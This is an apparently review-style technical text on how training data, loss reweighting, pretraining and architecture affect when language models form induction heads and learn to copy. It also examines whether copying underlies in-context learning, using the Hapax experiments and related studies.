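Varying a whole corpus can show which kinds of text lead models to learn copying, but not which documents were responsible in a particular training run. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimates which documents these were, then tests the estimates by retraining the model with those documents removed or duplicated. Other researchers have tried to make models copy sooner or better by reweighting tokens, adding repeated sentences, training on another corpus first or changing the architecture.

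### Estimating each document's influence on a head

The first step is to choose an attention head and find out when it forms. In Pythia-14M, the researchers chose the strongest induction head, whose prefix-matching score rose sharply between about updates 1,200 and 2,000. To follow this rise closely, they retrained the model with its original settings and saved more checkpoints. They then examined all 1,024,000 training samples from updates 1,000 to 1,999.

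The next step is to compute a *probe score*, a single number for how well the head copies. The inputs are random sequences that repeat. Whenever a token has occurred before, the probe measures how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token that followed it last time. The researchers also tried a probe that measured only attention, but it picked out less effective samples.

The third step estimates how each training sample z affected the probe score f, using an *influence function*:

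influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ∇L(z) and ∇f are the gradients of the loss on the sample and of the probe score. Each gradient describes how its quantity would change if each weight increased slightly. H describes how sharply the overall training loss curves as the weights change. All three cover only the chosen head's weights.

The formula comes from imagining that one sample counts slightly more in training. If its extra weight is ε, the model's trained weights shift by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying this shift by ∇f gives the change in the probe score. Suppose a head has only one weight, and increasing it lowers the loss on a sample at a rate of 2 and raises the probe score at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −(−2) × 3 / 4 = 1.5. The positive sign means that more training on this sample should make the head copy better.

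A real head has too many weights for an exact calculation. One head in Pythia-160M has about 197,000 weights, so H would have almost 39 billion entries. The researchers approximate H from simpler statistics about the inputs and gradients of each of the head's matrices.

The formula also assumes that the weights have reached a minimum of the loss, which isn't true of a head still forming. And it counts only direct effects on the chosen head. If a document helped mainly by improving the previous-token head in an earlier layer, the induction head's influence scores wouldn't reflect that. The scores are therefore only predictions, and the fourth step, retraining, tests them.

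### Removing or doubling the documents

The researchers retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. They removed a sample by ignoring its gradient, or doubled it by inserting an extra copy at a chosen point, such as update 900 for the 14M model. They usually changed just under 10% of the samples they had examined, but doubled about 12% for the 160M model.

Removing the high-influence samples delayed or suppressed the induction head at all four sizes, while doubling them made it form sooner. Removing or doubling the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Targeting previous-token heads instead gave similar results.

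Many of the top-ranked samples were extremely repetitive. One was an XML file of colour settings that repeated long strings of characters almost unchanged. Others included program code, a mathematics question written in LaTeX, rows from a university database, and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". But the method detected more than repetition, since inserting random samples matched for source, repeated pairs and triplets of tokens, and other properties had a smaller effect than inserting the high-influence samples.

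The selected samples also helped the model's other induction heads. In Pythia-14M, samples chosen for one induction head had about ten times as much estimated influence on induction heads as on most other heads. In the 160M model, the heads sometimes compensated for one another, with one head's score falling by 0.26 while others rose.

Attribution took 11.6 GPU-hours for the 14M model and 47.3 for the 160M model. The researchers also applied it to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours. The top samples for the OLMo-2 models included lists of episode titles and tables of monthly figures, which repeated a template with different details. The researchers did not retrain these larger models, so nobody has tested whether those samples affect when the heads form.

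### Why documents affect the pace more than the outcome

In Pythia-14M, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. These samples were spread evenly through the period the researchers examined, so a sudden supply of helpful documents can't explain the sudden rise in the head's score. High-influence samples from earlier or later in training also worked when the researchers moved them to updates 1,400 to 1,500.

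The score even rose when they ignored a random 95% of the samples. This is plausible because each update still used about 51 of its 1,024 samples, and on average about five of those would have come from the top 10%. The remaining text had the same mixture of sources as the full corpus. The result fits the evidence that, with large batches, the number of updates matters more than the number of tokens.

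The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or doubled the high-influence samples. These samples therefore affected how quickly the heads formed, but the final scores depended on the corpus as a whole. Removing the top 10% still left at least half of the total influence, spread over hundreds of thousands of other samples. A corpus with far less useful repetition might never produce the heads, as happened with the artificial bracket language.

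The same experiments tested the link between induction heads and in-context learning. The researchers measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a Wikipedia text than on the first 50 tokens. Removing the high-influence samples reduced this benefit from context, and doubling them increased it.

Like the smeared-key experiment, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the data affected every part of the model, not just its induction heads. A repetitive XML file could also teach the model to recognise file formats or use earlier text in other ways. Smearing the keys has a similar weakness because it changed every head. Disabling the induction heads in the retrained models would show more directly how much of the change in in-context learning depends on them.

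### Generating text from the same patterns

The researchers also turned their findings into new training text. They gave the 2,000 highest-ranked samples from Pythia-14M to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate more examples of each. Inserting this text raised the induction scores of all four models:

| Model | Samples added | Score without them | Score with them |
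|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

These scores come from the end of the period in which the heads form, so they measure how quickly the heads develop, not the level they finally reach. The 160M model's own patterns raised its score only to 0.521, less than patterns from the 14M model did. Developers might therefore be able to use a small model to find useful patterns with less compute, then train a larger model on them.

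Generated text worked better than real documents in small amounts but worse when the researchers added 100,000 samples. They suggest that the generated text ran out of variety. Real documents worked better when spread over 500 updates than when inserted all at once.

### Giving copyable tokens more weight

An experimenter can change how much each token counts in the training loss without changing the documents. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) did this in a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads.

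They chose the tokens by measuring *susceptibility*, which links each token to each head. To measure it, they randomly varied the head's weights around their trained values and recorded the effects on the average loss and on that token's loss:

susceptibility = −covariance(rise in average loss, token's loss − average loss)

Each token gets 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and Murfet used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these numbers vary. The second direction mostly separated tokens that complete a repeated pair from others, such as word endings. For example, the repeated parts of a rare biological term had strongly negative scores in this direction from the term's second appearance onwards.

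Tokens with a score below −2 received a new weight in the loss, tokens above 0 kept their normal weight of 1, and tokens in between got an intermediate weight. If the new weight was 4, a token with a score of −1 counted 2.5 times. Wang and Murfet trained four models, with different random seeds, at each setting:

| Weight on strong induction tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads formed |
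| 1 (normal training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Heads formed sooner and scored higher |
| 4 | Heads formed sooner and scored higher, and there were often three |

With a weight of 0, the repeated text was still in the context, but the model was not directly trained to predict it. This is close to masking the loss on copyable tokens.

Any change to the weights, including one that strengthened copying, raised the loss on the original text. The measurements also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet note that the second direction largely matches a simple definition of repeated pairs, so a plain search for repeated pairs might have found most of the same tokens with almost no computation. But susceptibilities could also target structures that have no simple definition.

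### Adding repeated sentences to ordinary text

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) tested ways to reward copying that need less compute, mainly in models that do not use standard attention. A standard transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. *Linear attention* compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size store, which saves memory but makes exact retrieval harder.

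After ordinary training, a standard transformer correctly predicted 95.4% of the second copy of a repeated 2,048-token passage. DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, predicted 56% correctly, not much better than the roughly 50% it could achieve without seeing the first copy.

The researchers trained models with about 340 million weights on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. In the data for the last 20% of training, they copied passages averaging 64 tokens to later places in the same context, aiming for about 10% of all tokens to be copies. This repeats text within a context, which is different from the harmful practice of duplicating whole documents.

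They also tried giving more weight to tokens that benefited from distant context. For each token, they compared the model's probability given the full context with its probability given at most the last 512 tokens. If the full context raised the probability by a factor of more than e (about 2.7), they multiplied the token's weight by that factor, up to 5. A rise from 20% to 60% would triple the weight, while a rise from 20% to 40% would leave it unchanged. This method can reward only retrieval that the model has already begun to learn.

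The table gives results for Kimi Delta Attention, the linear-attention design with the best overall retrieval. "Extraction" means finding requested details in a document. In the "exact cue" test, the prompt ended with the four words that came right before the answer in the document.

| Training | Extraction | Exact cue | Loss on new text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0% | 43.6% | 2.344 |
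| Rare repeated pairs count five times | 23.6% | 49.5% | 2.360 |
| Extra weight for distant context | 29.5% | 51.7% | 2.377 |
| Repeated sentences | 31.1% | 58.7% | 2.356 |
| Repeated sentences and extra weight for distant context | 39.1% | 66.1% | 2.398 |

Repeated sentences greatly improved extraction accuracy and increased loss only slightly. Raising the target from 10% to 22% of tokens improved accuracy by only 1 percentage point but doubled the increase in loss. At 58%, accuracy was lower than at 10%. Each setting had only one run, so the small differences could be due to chance.

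Repeated sentences also helped the standard transformer that the study included for comparison. Its extraction accuracy rose from about 52% to 58%, and its accuracy with an exact cue rose from 68% to 78%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed, from 26.2 to 26.3. This suggests that ordinary training leaves room for improvement even in a model that can already copy.

None of these experiments measured when copying began. However, tests with a smaller Kimi Delta Attention model suggest that introducing repetition early is worthwhile. Adding about 10% repetition throughout training improved accuracy with an exact cue by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 8.0 points when the repetition was confined to the last 10% of training. The loss increased by 0.029 nats in both cases. The model trained with repetition throughout also saw far more repeated text, so its larger gain could come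 from the earlier start, the extra repetition, or both.

### Training on another corpus first

An experimenter can also try to build the copying circuit before the main training starts. *What Survives the Reset* tests this with its 12-layer model. The researchers first trained the model on one corpus, then replaced everything tied to the old vocabulary (the tokeniser, token vectors and output layer) and trained it on new English text. Any benefit of the first phase therefore had to come from the layers in between.

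After 10 million words of the second phase, perplexity was up to 45% lower in models trained first on English than in models that started from random weights. Training first on German or Turkish lowered it by up to 35% and 37%, respectively, so most of the benefit was not specific to English. Sequences of parts of speech lowered it by 20%, and the bracket language by 11%.

In longer runs, the advantage of a first phase was greatest when only the models that had one had induction heads, and it shrank sharply as the other models formed their own. By 300 million words, the advantage from English was about 1%, within the variation between seeds. The bracket language still gave an advantage of 3%, though it had not produced induction heads in the first phase, so it must have helped in some other way.

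To find out what had carried over, the researchers moved parts of an English-trained model into a model with random weights. They then trained it on 30 million words and measured how much of the full benefit it had gained:

| Parts moved into the random model | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |

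They also did the reverse, replacing the copying circuit and the first layer that supports it with random weights and keeping the rest of the English-trained model. Only 6% of the benefit remained, so most of the benefit depended on the replaced parts.

The first layer matters because its perceptron supplies a signal that is the same at every position. A previous-token head needs this signal because it has to attend by position alone. The model's position codes rotate the signal by a different amount at each position, which lets the head attend to the token one place back.

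The researchers also wrote the whole circuit by hand into a model with random weights. They used measurements from the English-trained model but copied none of its weights. After 30 million words, the median perplexity was 70.5 with the hand-built circuit, 70.9 with the full first phase and 88.4 with neither. So the first phase mainly gave the model a working method for copying rather than knowledge of English.

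A first phase requires extra training. If it covers 100 million words, a model that is 10 million words into the second phase has read 11 times as much text as one that started that phase from random weights. The paper cites work by Stern and colleagues, who found that a first phase was no better than using the same computation to train on natural language. The method makes most sense when text in the target language is scarce but other text is plentiful. A very short first phase can also raise perplexity. After a first phase of only 1 million words of English, German or Turkish, perplexity 10 or 30 million words into the second phase was 24% to 51% higher than when starting from random weights.

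### Building copying into the output

*Copy-Paste Language Models* describes a change to the architecture instead of the training text. An extra component, the *copy-paste head*, compares the model's current state with its state at every earlier position. It turns the results into a probability for each position and adds up the probabilities of positions that hold the same token. The final prediction is a mixture:

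final probability = (1 − λ) × ordinary probability + λ × copying probability

The model learns λ, the share it gives to copying, from the usual training loss. If λ is 0.72 and a token has an ordinary probability of 1% and a copying probability of 95%, its final probability is about 69%.

Standard transformers can already attend to any earlier token, but the researchers argue that the output layer makes copying hard to learn. That layer turns a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers into scores for about 49,000 tokens, and the training signal loses more than 99% of its size as it passes back through the layer. The copy-paste head chooses between positions in the context instead of tokens in the vocabulary, so more of the signal gets through.

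They tested this on sequences that repeated a single random symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, an ordinary model with 135 million weights reached only 34% accuracy, while a model with the copy-paste head solved the task. The head did not improve models that read bytes, which have a vocabulary of only 257. These results fit the earlier suggestion that a large vocabulary can delay copying by making the output step harder to learn, but they did not measure when copying began in either kind of model.

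For the main comparison, they trained models with 1.7 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. Models with the copy-paste head reached the ordinary models' final loss about 1.25 times as fast with full attention and twice as fast with a *sliding window*, in which each layer can attend only to the last 256 tokens. The hybrid models mixed both kinds of layer. In the table, each cell gives the score without and then with the copy-paste head:

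| Attention | RULER | BABILong | LongBench | Finding a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 33.6 → 39.6 | 26.4 → 32.0 | 10.4 → 12.2 | 49.7 → 54.8 |
| Hybrid | 33.2 → 37.8 | 27.7 → 32.9 | 9.5 → 14.3 | 58.2 → 83.6 |
| Sliding window | 7.9 → 29.2 | 13.8 → 16.1 | 7.4 → 13.4 | 14.3 → 99.4 |

RULER and BABILong contain artificial retrieval and reasoning tasks, while LongBench includes document question answering, summarization and code tasks. For the last test, the researchers hid a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of filler. The sliding-window model improved most because the copy-paste head could reach text that the model's layers could no longer attend to. The improvement was smaller on BABILong, where finding a fact is often only part of the task. The full-attention model's summarization score fell from 11.8 to 10.2, so better copying doesn't improve every use of a long text.

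The extra head slowed training by about 3% in a model with 1.7 billion weights, and it slowed generation by 1% to 4%. Its main disadvantage is that a developer has to include it from the start to get the full benefit. When the researchers stopped its training signal from reaching the rest of the model, most of the improvement disappeared.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it improved | Effect on ordinary prediction |
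|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling high-influence documents | Frequent checkpoints and gradients for every sample | Induction heads formed sooner in models of up to 160M weights | No clear harm in tests on three models |
| Reweighting by susceptibility | About 500 times the computation of training | Induction heads formed sooner, and sometimes more of them formed | Higher loss on the original text |
| Adding repeated sentences | A simple edit to the training text | Extraction rose from 21% to 31% in a linear-attention model | Loss rose by 0.012 nats |
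| Training on another corpus first | A second corpus and extra training | Perplexity was up to 45% lower after 10M words | Little lasting benefit, and harm if the first phase is too short |
| Adding a copy-paste head | A new architecture, trained from the start | RULER score rose from 34 to 40 with full attention | Lower loss |

The best method depends on the goal. Finding out why a head formed requires data attribution, since the other methods don't identify particular documents. If there are only a few million words of target text, training first on another language could help a great deal. For a standard transformer that will train on hundreds of billions of tokens, making copying appear earlier has little benefit by itself, because it usually appears in the first few percent of training anyway. Repeated sentences or a copy-paste head would be more useful for such a model, since both improved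 retrieval at the end of training.

Whatever the method, the experimenter should check that ordinary language modelling hasn't suffered. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained DeltaNet further on copying alone, its accuracy on repeated passages of 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8%, but its accuracy on text that hadn't appeared earlier in the context fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

The basic check is to compare the changed model with an unchanged one on new text from the original corpus, without added repetition. Both models should have the same tokeniser and amount of training. If the method adds training, as a first phase does, the unchanged model should get an equal amount of extra training on ordinary text.

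An average loss can still hide damage. Suppose 10% of tokens complete a repeated pair. If the loss falls by 0.2 nats on those tokens and rises by 0.02 on the rest, the average falls by 0.002, even though the model has become worse at predicting 90% of the tokens. Reporting the two groups separately is therefore important. In a similar check, the copy-paste models also improved on tokens they did not copy.

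Lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its factual knowledge, so it's also useful to test it on questions whose answers aren't in the prompt. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* did this with PopQA, a set of factual questions, and found no clear decline after doubling high-influence documents. All these comparisons need several random seeds, because a difference of 0.01 nats means little if runs that differ only in their seed vary by as much. They should also continue well past the point where copying begins, since an early advantage can disappear once the unchanged model forms its own induction heads.

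## What happens when copying is not rewarded

Researchers have studied induction heads closely partly because they might explain more than copying. A trained language model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, such as naming the capital of each country, even when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads account for most of this ability. Researchers later tested the idea by training a model that got no reward for copying. It copied far less, but it learned such tasks from examples about as well as an ordinary model.

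### The hypothesis and its evidence

The strongest form of the hypothesis is that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in a finished model, and that in-context learning begins during training when these heads form. The first claim also covers "fuzzy" induction heads, which match similar but not identical items, such as a word and its translation.

Olsson and colleagues gave six lines of evidence and rated each one. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads produce *most* in-context learning:

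| Evidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys change when both appear | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Disabling induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong without MLP layers, medium with them; causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also perform abstract tasks | – | Plausibility only |
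| The known mechanism could also work on meanings | Weak, and only without MLP layers | – |
| Small and large models give similar measurements | – | Analogy |

Only the second and third lines come from experiments that changed something, and both are strongest in small models.

The fourth line of evidence rests on a few examples. In one test, each line of text paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination, as in "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". One head in a model with 13 billion weights put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pair of categories, even when the words were different. The same head also behaved as an induction head on random tokens. This shows that one head can match both categories and exact tokens, but it doesn't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

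Olsson and colleagues also described a rival explanation for the timing. At the phase change, a model may be learning a general ability to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads and other forms of in-context learning would then both result from this change, and neither would cause the other.

Barez and colleagues point out that disabling a head in a finished model can show that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the ability developed because the head formed. Such tests therefore can't settle the second part of the hypothesis.

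### Two meanings of in-context learning

*In-context learning* has two common meanings. The narrower one is *few-shot learning*, the ability to perform a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. The broader one is that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. Olsson and colleagues used the broader meaning and measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, which later researchers call the *token-loss difference*.

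Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two measures depend on different heads. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

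Yin and Steinhardt disabled attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most. Disabling induction heads also seemed to reduce it, but some of those heads scored high on both the induction and function-vector measures. When the top function-vector heads were left alone, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads in models with more than 1 billion weights. In models with more than 345 million weights, however, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads.

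Induction heads could still have been important earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at about update 1,000 and function-vector heads at about update 16,000. Many heads changed from induction heads to function-vector heads, and none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt therefore suggested that induction heads may help models develop the more complex function-vector heads. They proposed testing this by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still developed.

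### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (November 2025), which they later revised and retitled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their method, Hapax, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

Hapax leaves the text unchanged but ignores the loss on some tokens. If a token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context, the token doesn't count. Take the sentence "the cat sat and the cat sat down", with one token per word. The first four words all count, and the rule treats the others as follows:

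| Word | Pair it completes | Pair seen earlier? | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (5th) | and the | No | Yes |
| cat (6th) | the cat | Yes | No |
| sat (7th) | cat sat | Yes | No |
| down (8th) | sat down | No | Yes |

The fifth word counts toward the loss even though "the" has occurred before, because an induction head couldn't have predicted it from "and". The loss is the average over the six remaining words. The model still receives "cat" and "sat" as input when it predicts later words.

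The last row shows that Hapax trains the model to avoid copying, as well as removing the reward for it. An induction head would predict "and" after the second "sat", because "and" followed the first one. That prediction is wrong and receives the full penalty, while a correct copy receives no reward. This pressure against copying matters for interpreting some of the results.

The researchers chose this method after more direct ones had failed. With those methods, the model still learned to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. Penalising the attention pattern of induction heads led the model to copy in a slightly different way. The researchers also tried resetting any head to random weights once its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. In a model with 160 million weights, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training.

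Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion weights, using Pythia's settings and the Pile as the training text. Each processed 41.7 billion tokens in 19,900 updates. For the Hapax model, 13.2 billion of those tokens, or 31.7%, did not count. They also trained a control model in which an equal share of tokens, chosen at random, did not count. After 5,000 updates, the three compared as follows:

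| Tokens left out of the loss | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| 31.7%, chosen at random | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| 31.7%, predictable by copying | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The Hapax model copied badly because of which tokens were missing. The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model had fewer tokens to learn from.

By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. At update 5,000 it had been 86% lower, so the Hapax model probably kept slowly learning to copy without being rewarded for it. It also did much worse on few-shot tasks whose answer is in the prompt. When the task was to pick the first of five listed words, its accuracy was 17%, compared with 96% for the ordinary model.

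### Tasks whose answer is not in the context

The main test used 34 few-shot tasks in which the correct answer does not appear in the prompt. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should produce "Cairo". The actual prompts contained five examples each.

Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore tested each task again without any examples that shared the right answer. The table gives average accuracy at the end of training:

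| Type of task | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
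| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The Hapax model was only about one percentage point behind on the standard test, but it should have done much worse throughout if in-context learning depended on copying. Of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference, it did better on 13. With the answers excluded, it did better on 26 of 28.

Neither average is a neutral comparison, though. The standard test favours a model that repeats answers from the examples. One task, naming the instrument a musician plays, has only four possible answers. The ordinary model got 24% right, about the same as guessing among the four, while the Hapax model got 1%.

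The second test favours a model that avoids repeating answers, as Hapax trains a model to do. In the sentiment task, a passage is either positive or negative, so if the right answer is excluded from the five examples, they all have the opposite answer, and a model that follows them will fail. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 65% to 3%, while the Hapax model's rose from 17% to 37%. That rise doesn't show that the Hapax model learned more from the examples.

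The comparison is fairest on tasks with many possible answers, where excluding the right one changes almost nothing. The Hapax model did better than the ordinary model on most of these. It more often gave the correct past tense of verbs (78% compared with 55%) and the correct plurals (77% compared with 64%). But it was clearly worse at putting whole words into capital letters (59% compared with 78%). Both models did poorly on translation, where the Hapax model was ahead by less than two percentage points.

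A model could also answer some of these questions from its weights alone. But on most tasks both models did better with five examples than with one, so they were using the context to some extent.

The timing of few-shot learning bears on the second part of the hypothesis. In two further pairs of runs, the ordinary model's token-loss difference peaked at about update 1,600. Few-shot accuracy with the answers excluded stayed below 3% until about update 3,000, then rose in both the ordinary and the Hapax models. Copying therefore comes before few-shot learning in ordinary training, but it does not appear to be the cause, because suppressing it neither prevented nor delayed few-shot learning.

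Function-vector heads also developed in the Hapax model, and disabling them still harmed few-shot accuracy. This counts against the idea that they can form only after a model develops a full set of strong induction heads.

### Why the token-loss difference mostly records copying

The Hapax model seemed to have lost all in-context learning, as measured by the token-loss difference. In the two further pairs of runs, this difference settled at about 0.42 nats in the ordinary models. In the Hapax models, it stayed near zero until update 1,800 and then became negative, meaning that later tokens were harder to predict than earlier ones.

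A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose copying could predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 30% at position 500, because more pairs have occurred by then. All other tokens have a loss of 3 nats at both positions. Three models differ only in their loss on the copyable tokens:

| Model | Loss on copyable tokens | Average at token 50 | Average at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
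|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Neither copies nor avoids copying | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Avoids copying | 5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

The three models are equally good at predicting everything else, so here the measure records nothing but copying.

Şahin and colleagues checked this on real text by using only samples in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these samples, the ordinary model's improvement was no longer sudden. Its token-loss difference rose gradually and was not statistically significantly different from the Hapax model's. So the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues saw was mostly the onset of copying, while other uses of context developed more slowly.

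Another weakness of the measure is that it compares a model only with itself. Olsson and colleagues found almost the same score in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The large model was better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts.

A model with a higher score can still make worse predictions. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained a "looped" model, which passes its input through one block of layers twice. Its loss fell more between early and late tokens than an ordinary model's did, but at the end of the text its loss was still higher than the ordinary model's.

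### Evidence on the other side

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, removing the documents that helped induction heads form made in-context learning fall along with the heads, and doubling those documents made both rise. The paper presents this as direct causal evidence for the hypothesis, while accepting that a hidden common cause is possible. Although this seems to contradict the Hapax result, both studies found that less copying means a smaller difference in loss between early and late tokens. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used no other measure of in-context learning, so only the Hapax study tested whether few-shot learning falls as well.

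The models also differed in size. The data-attribution experiments used models with 14 million to 160 million weights. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, which had 70 million weights, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Induction heads may therefore matter more for few-shot learning in very small models.

Crosbie and Shutova present a more direct challenge in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, because they measured few-shot performance. Disabling a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B cut performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random guessing. Some of those heads may also have been function-vector heads, since Yin and Steinhardt found such an overlap in the models they studied. But Kapl and colleagues also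 found that few-shot performance fell when they disabled highly ranked induction heads, especially in looped models and models grown during training by duplicating layers.

The table sets the main results side by side, with a dash where a study's main result doesn't cover a measure:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Token-loss difference | Few-shot performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Disabled induction heads in small models | Fell | – |
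| Yin and Steinhardt | Disabled induction heads but spared function-vector heads | Fell in models above 345M weights | Little change above 1B weights |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Disabled a few induction heads in finished models | – | Fell by up to about 32% |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Removed or doubled training documents | Moved with the induction heads | – |
| Şahin and colleagues | Stopped rewarding copying during training | Became negative | About the same on tasks with new answers |

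Much of the apparent conflict is between the last two columns. The remaining disagreement is about how much trained models use induction heads in few-shot tasks. A model could use these heads heavily even if it didn't need them to learn such tasks.

### How far the Hapax result reaches

The main comparison used one random seed. Two more seeds gave similar patterns, but those runs used different hardware and a different number format, so they aren't exact repeats. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion weights, also gave similar results. The Hapax model scored 25.2% on the standard test and the ordinary model scored 23.0%. With the answers excluded, they scored 30.3% and 18.4%.

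All these models are small by current standards, and their training was short. The 1-billion-weight models were trained for 19,900 updates, about 14% of a full Pythia run. In Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models, function-vector heads strengthened until the end of training, so a lack of copying might still limit a model's performance later in training. Most of the tasks were also simple, and both models' accuracy was close to zero on several, so any harm would be hard to detect. The control with randomly chosen tokens ended at update 5,000, so it can't show how much of the Hapax model's advantage on some tasks came from concentrating its training on tokens that copying couldn't predict.

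Hapax also weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 80%, compared with one in the Hapax model. That head, or several weaker ones, could have been enough to help few-shot learning start.

A stricter version of Hapax partly addresses this. It also ignored the loss on tokens that completed a *similar* pair, which raised the share of tokens ignored to 52.5%. Accuracy on repeated random tokens was 89% lower than in the ordinary model. The stricter model still named capitals correctly 29% of the time, about as often as the ordinary model, and it was better at translation. But its average over all 34 tasks was only 10.9%. The rule removed so much useful training that this drop can't be attributed to the loss of copying.

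Even if one model can do without strong induction heads, ordinary models may still depend on them. Şahin and colleagues found a sign that the two kinds of model work differently when they disabled previous-token heads, which carry out the first half of the copying circuit. Removing the top two brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while accuracy in the Hapax models fell more gradually, which suggests that they relied on more heads. Researchers could test whether few-shot learning in ordinary models depends on copying by disabling their induction heads at checkpoints from about update 3,000 onward, when few-shot accuracy begins to rise.
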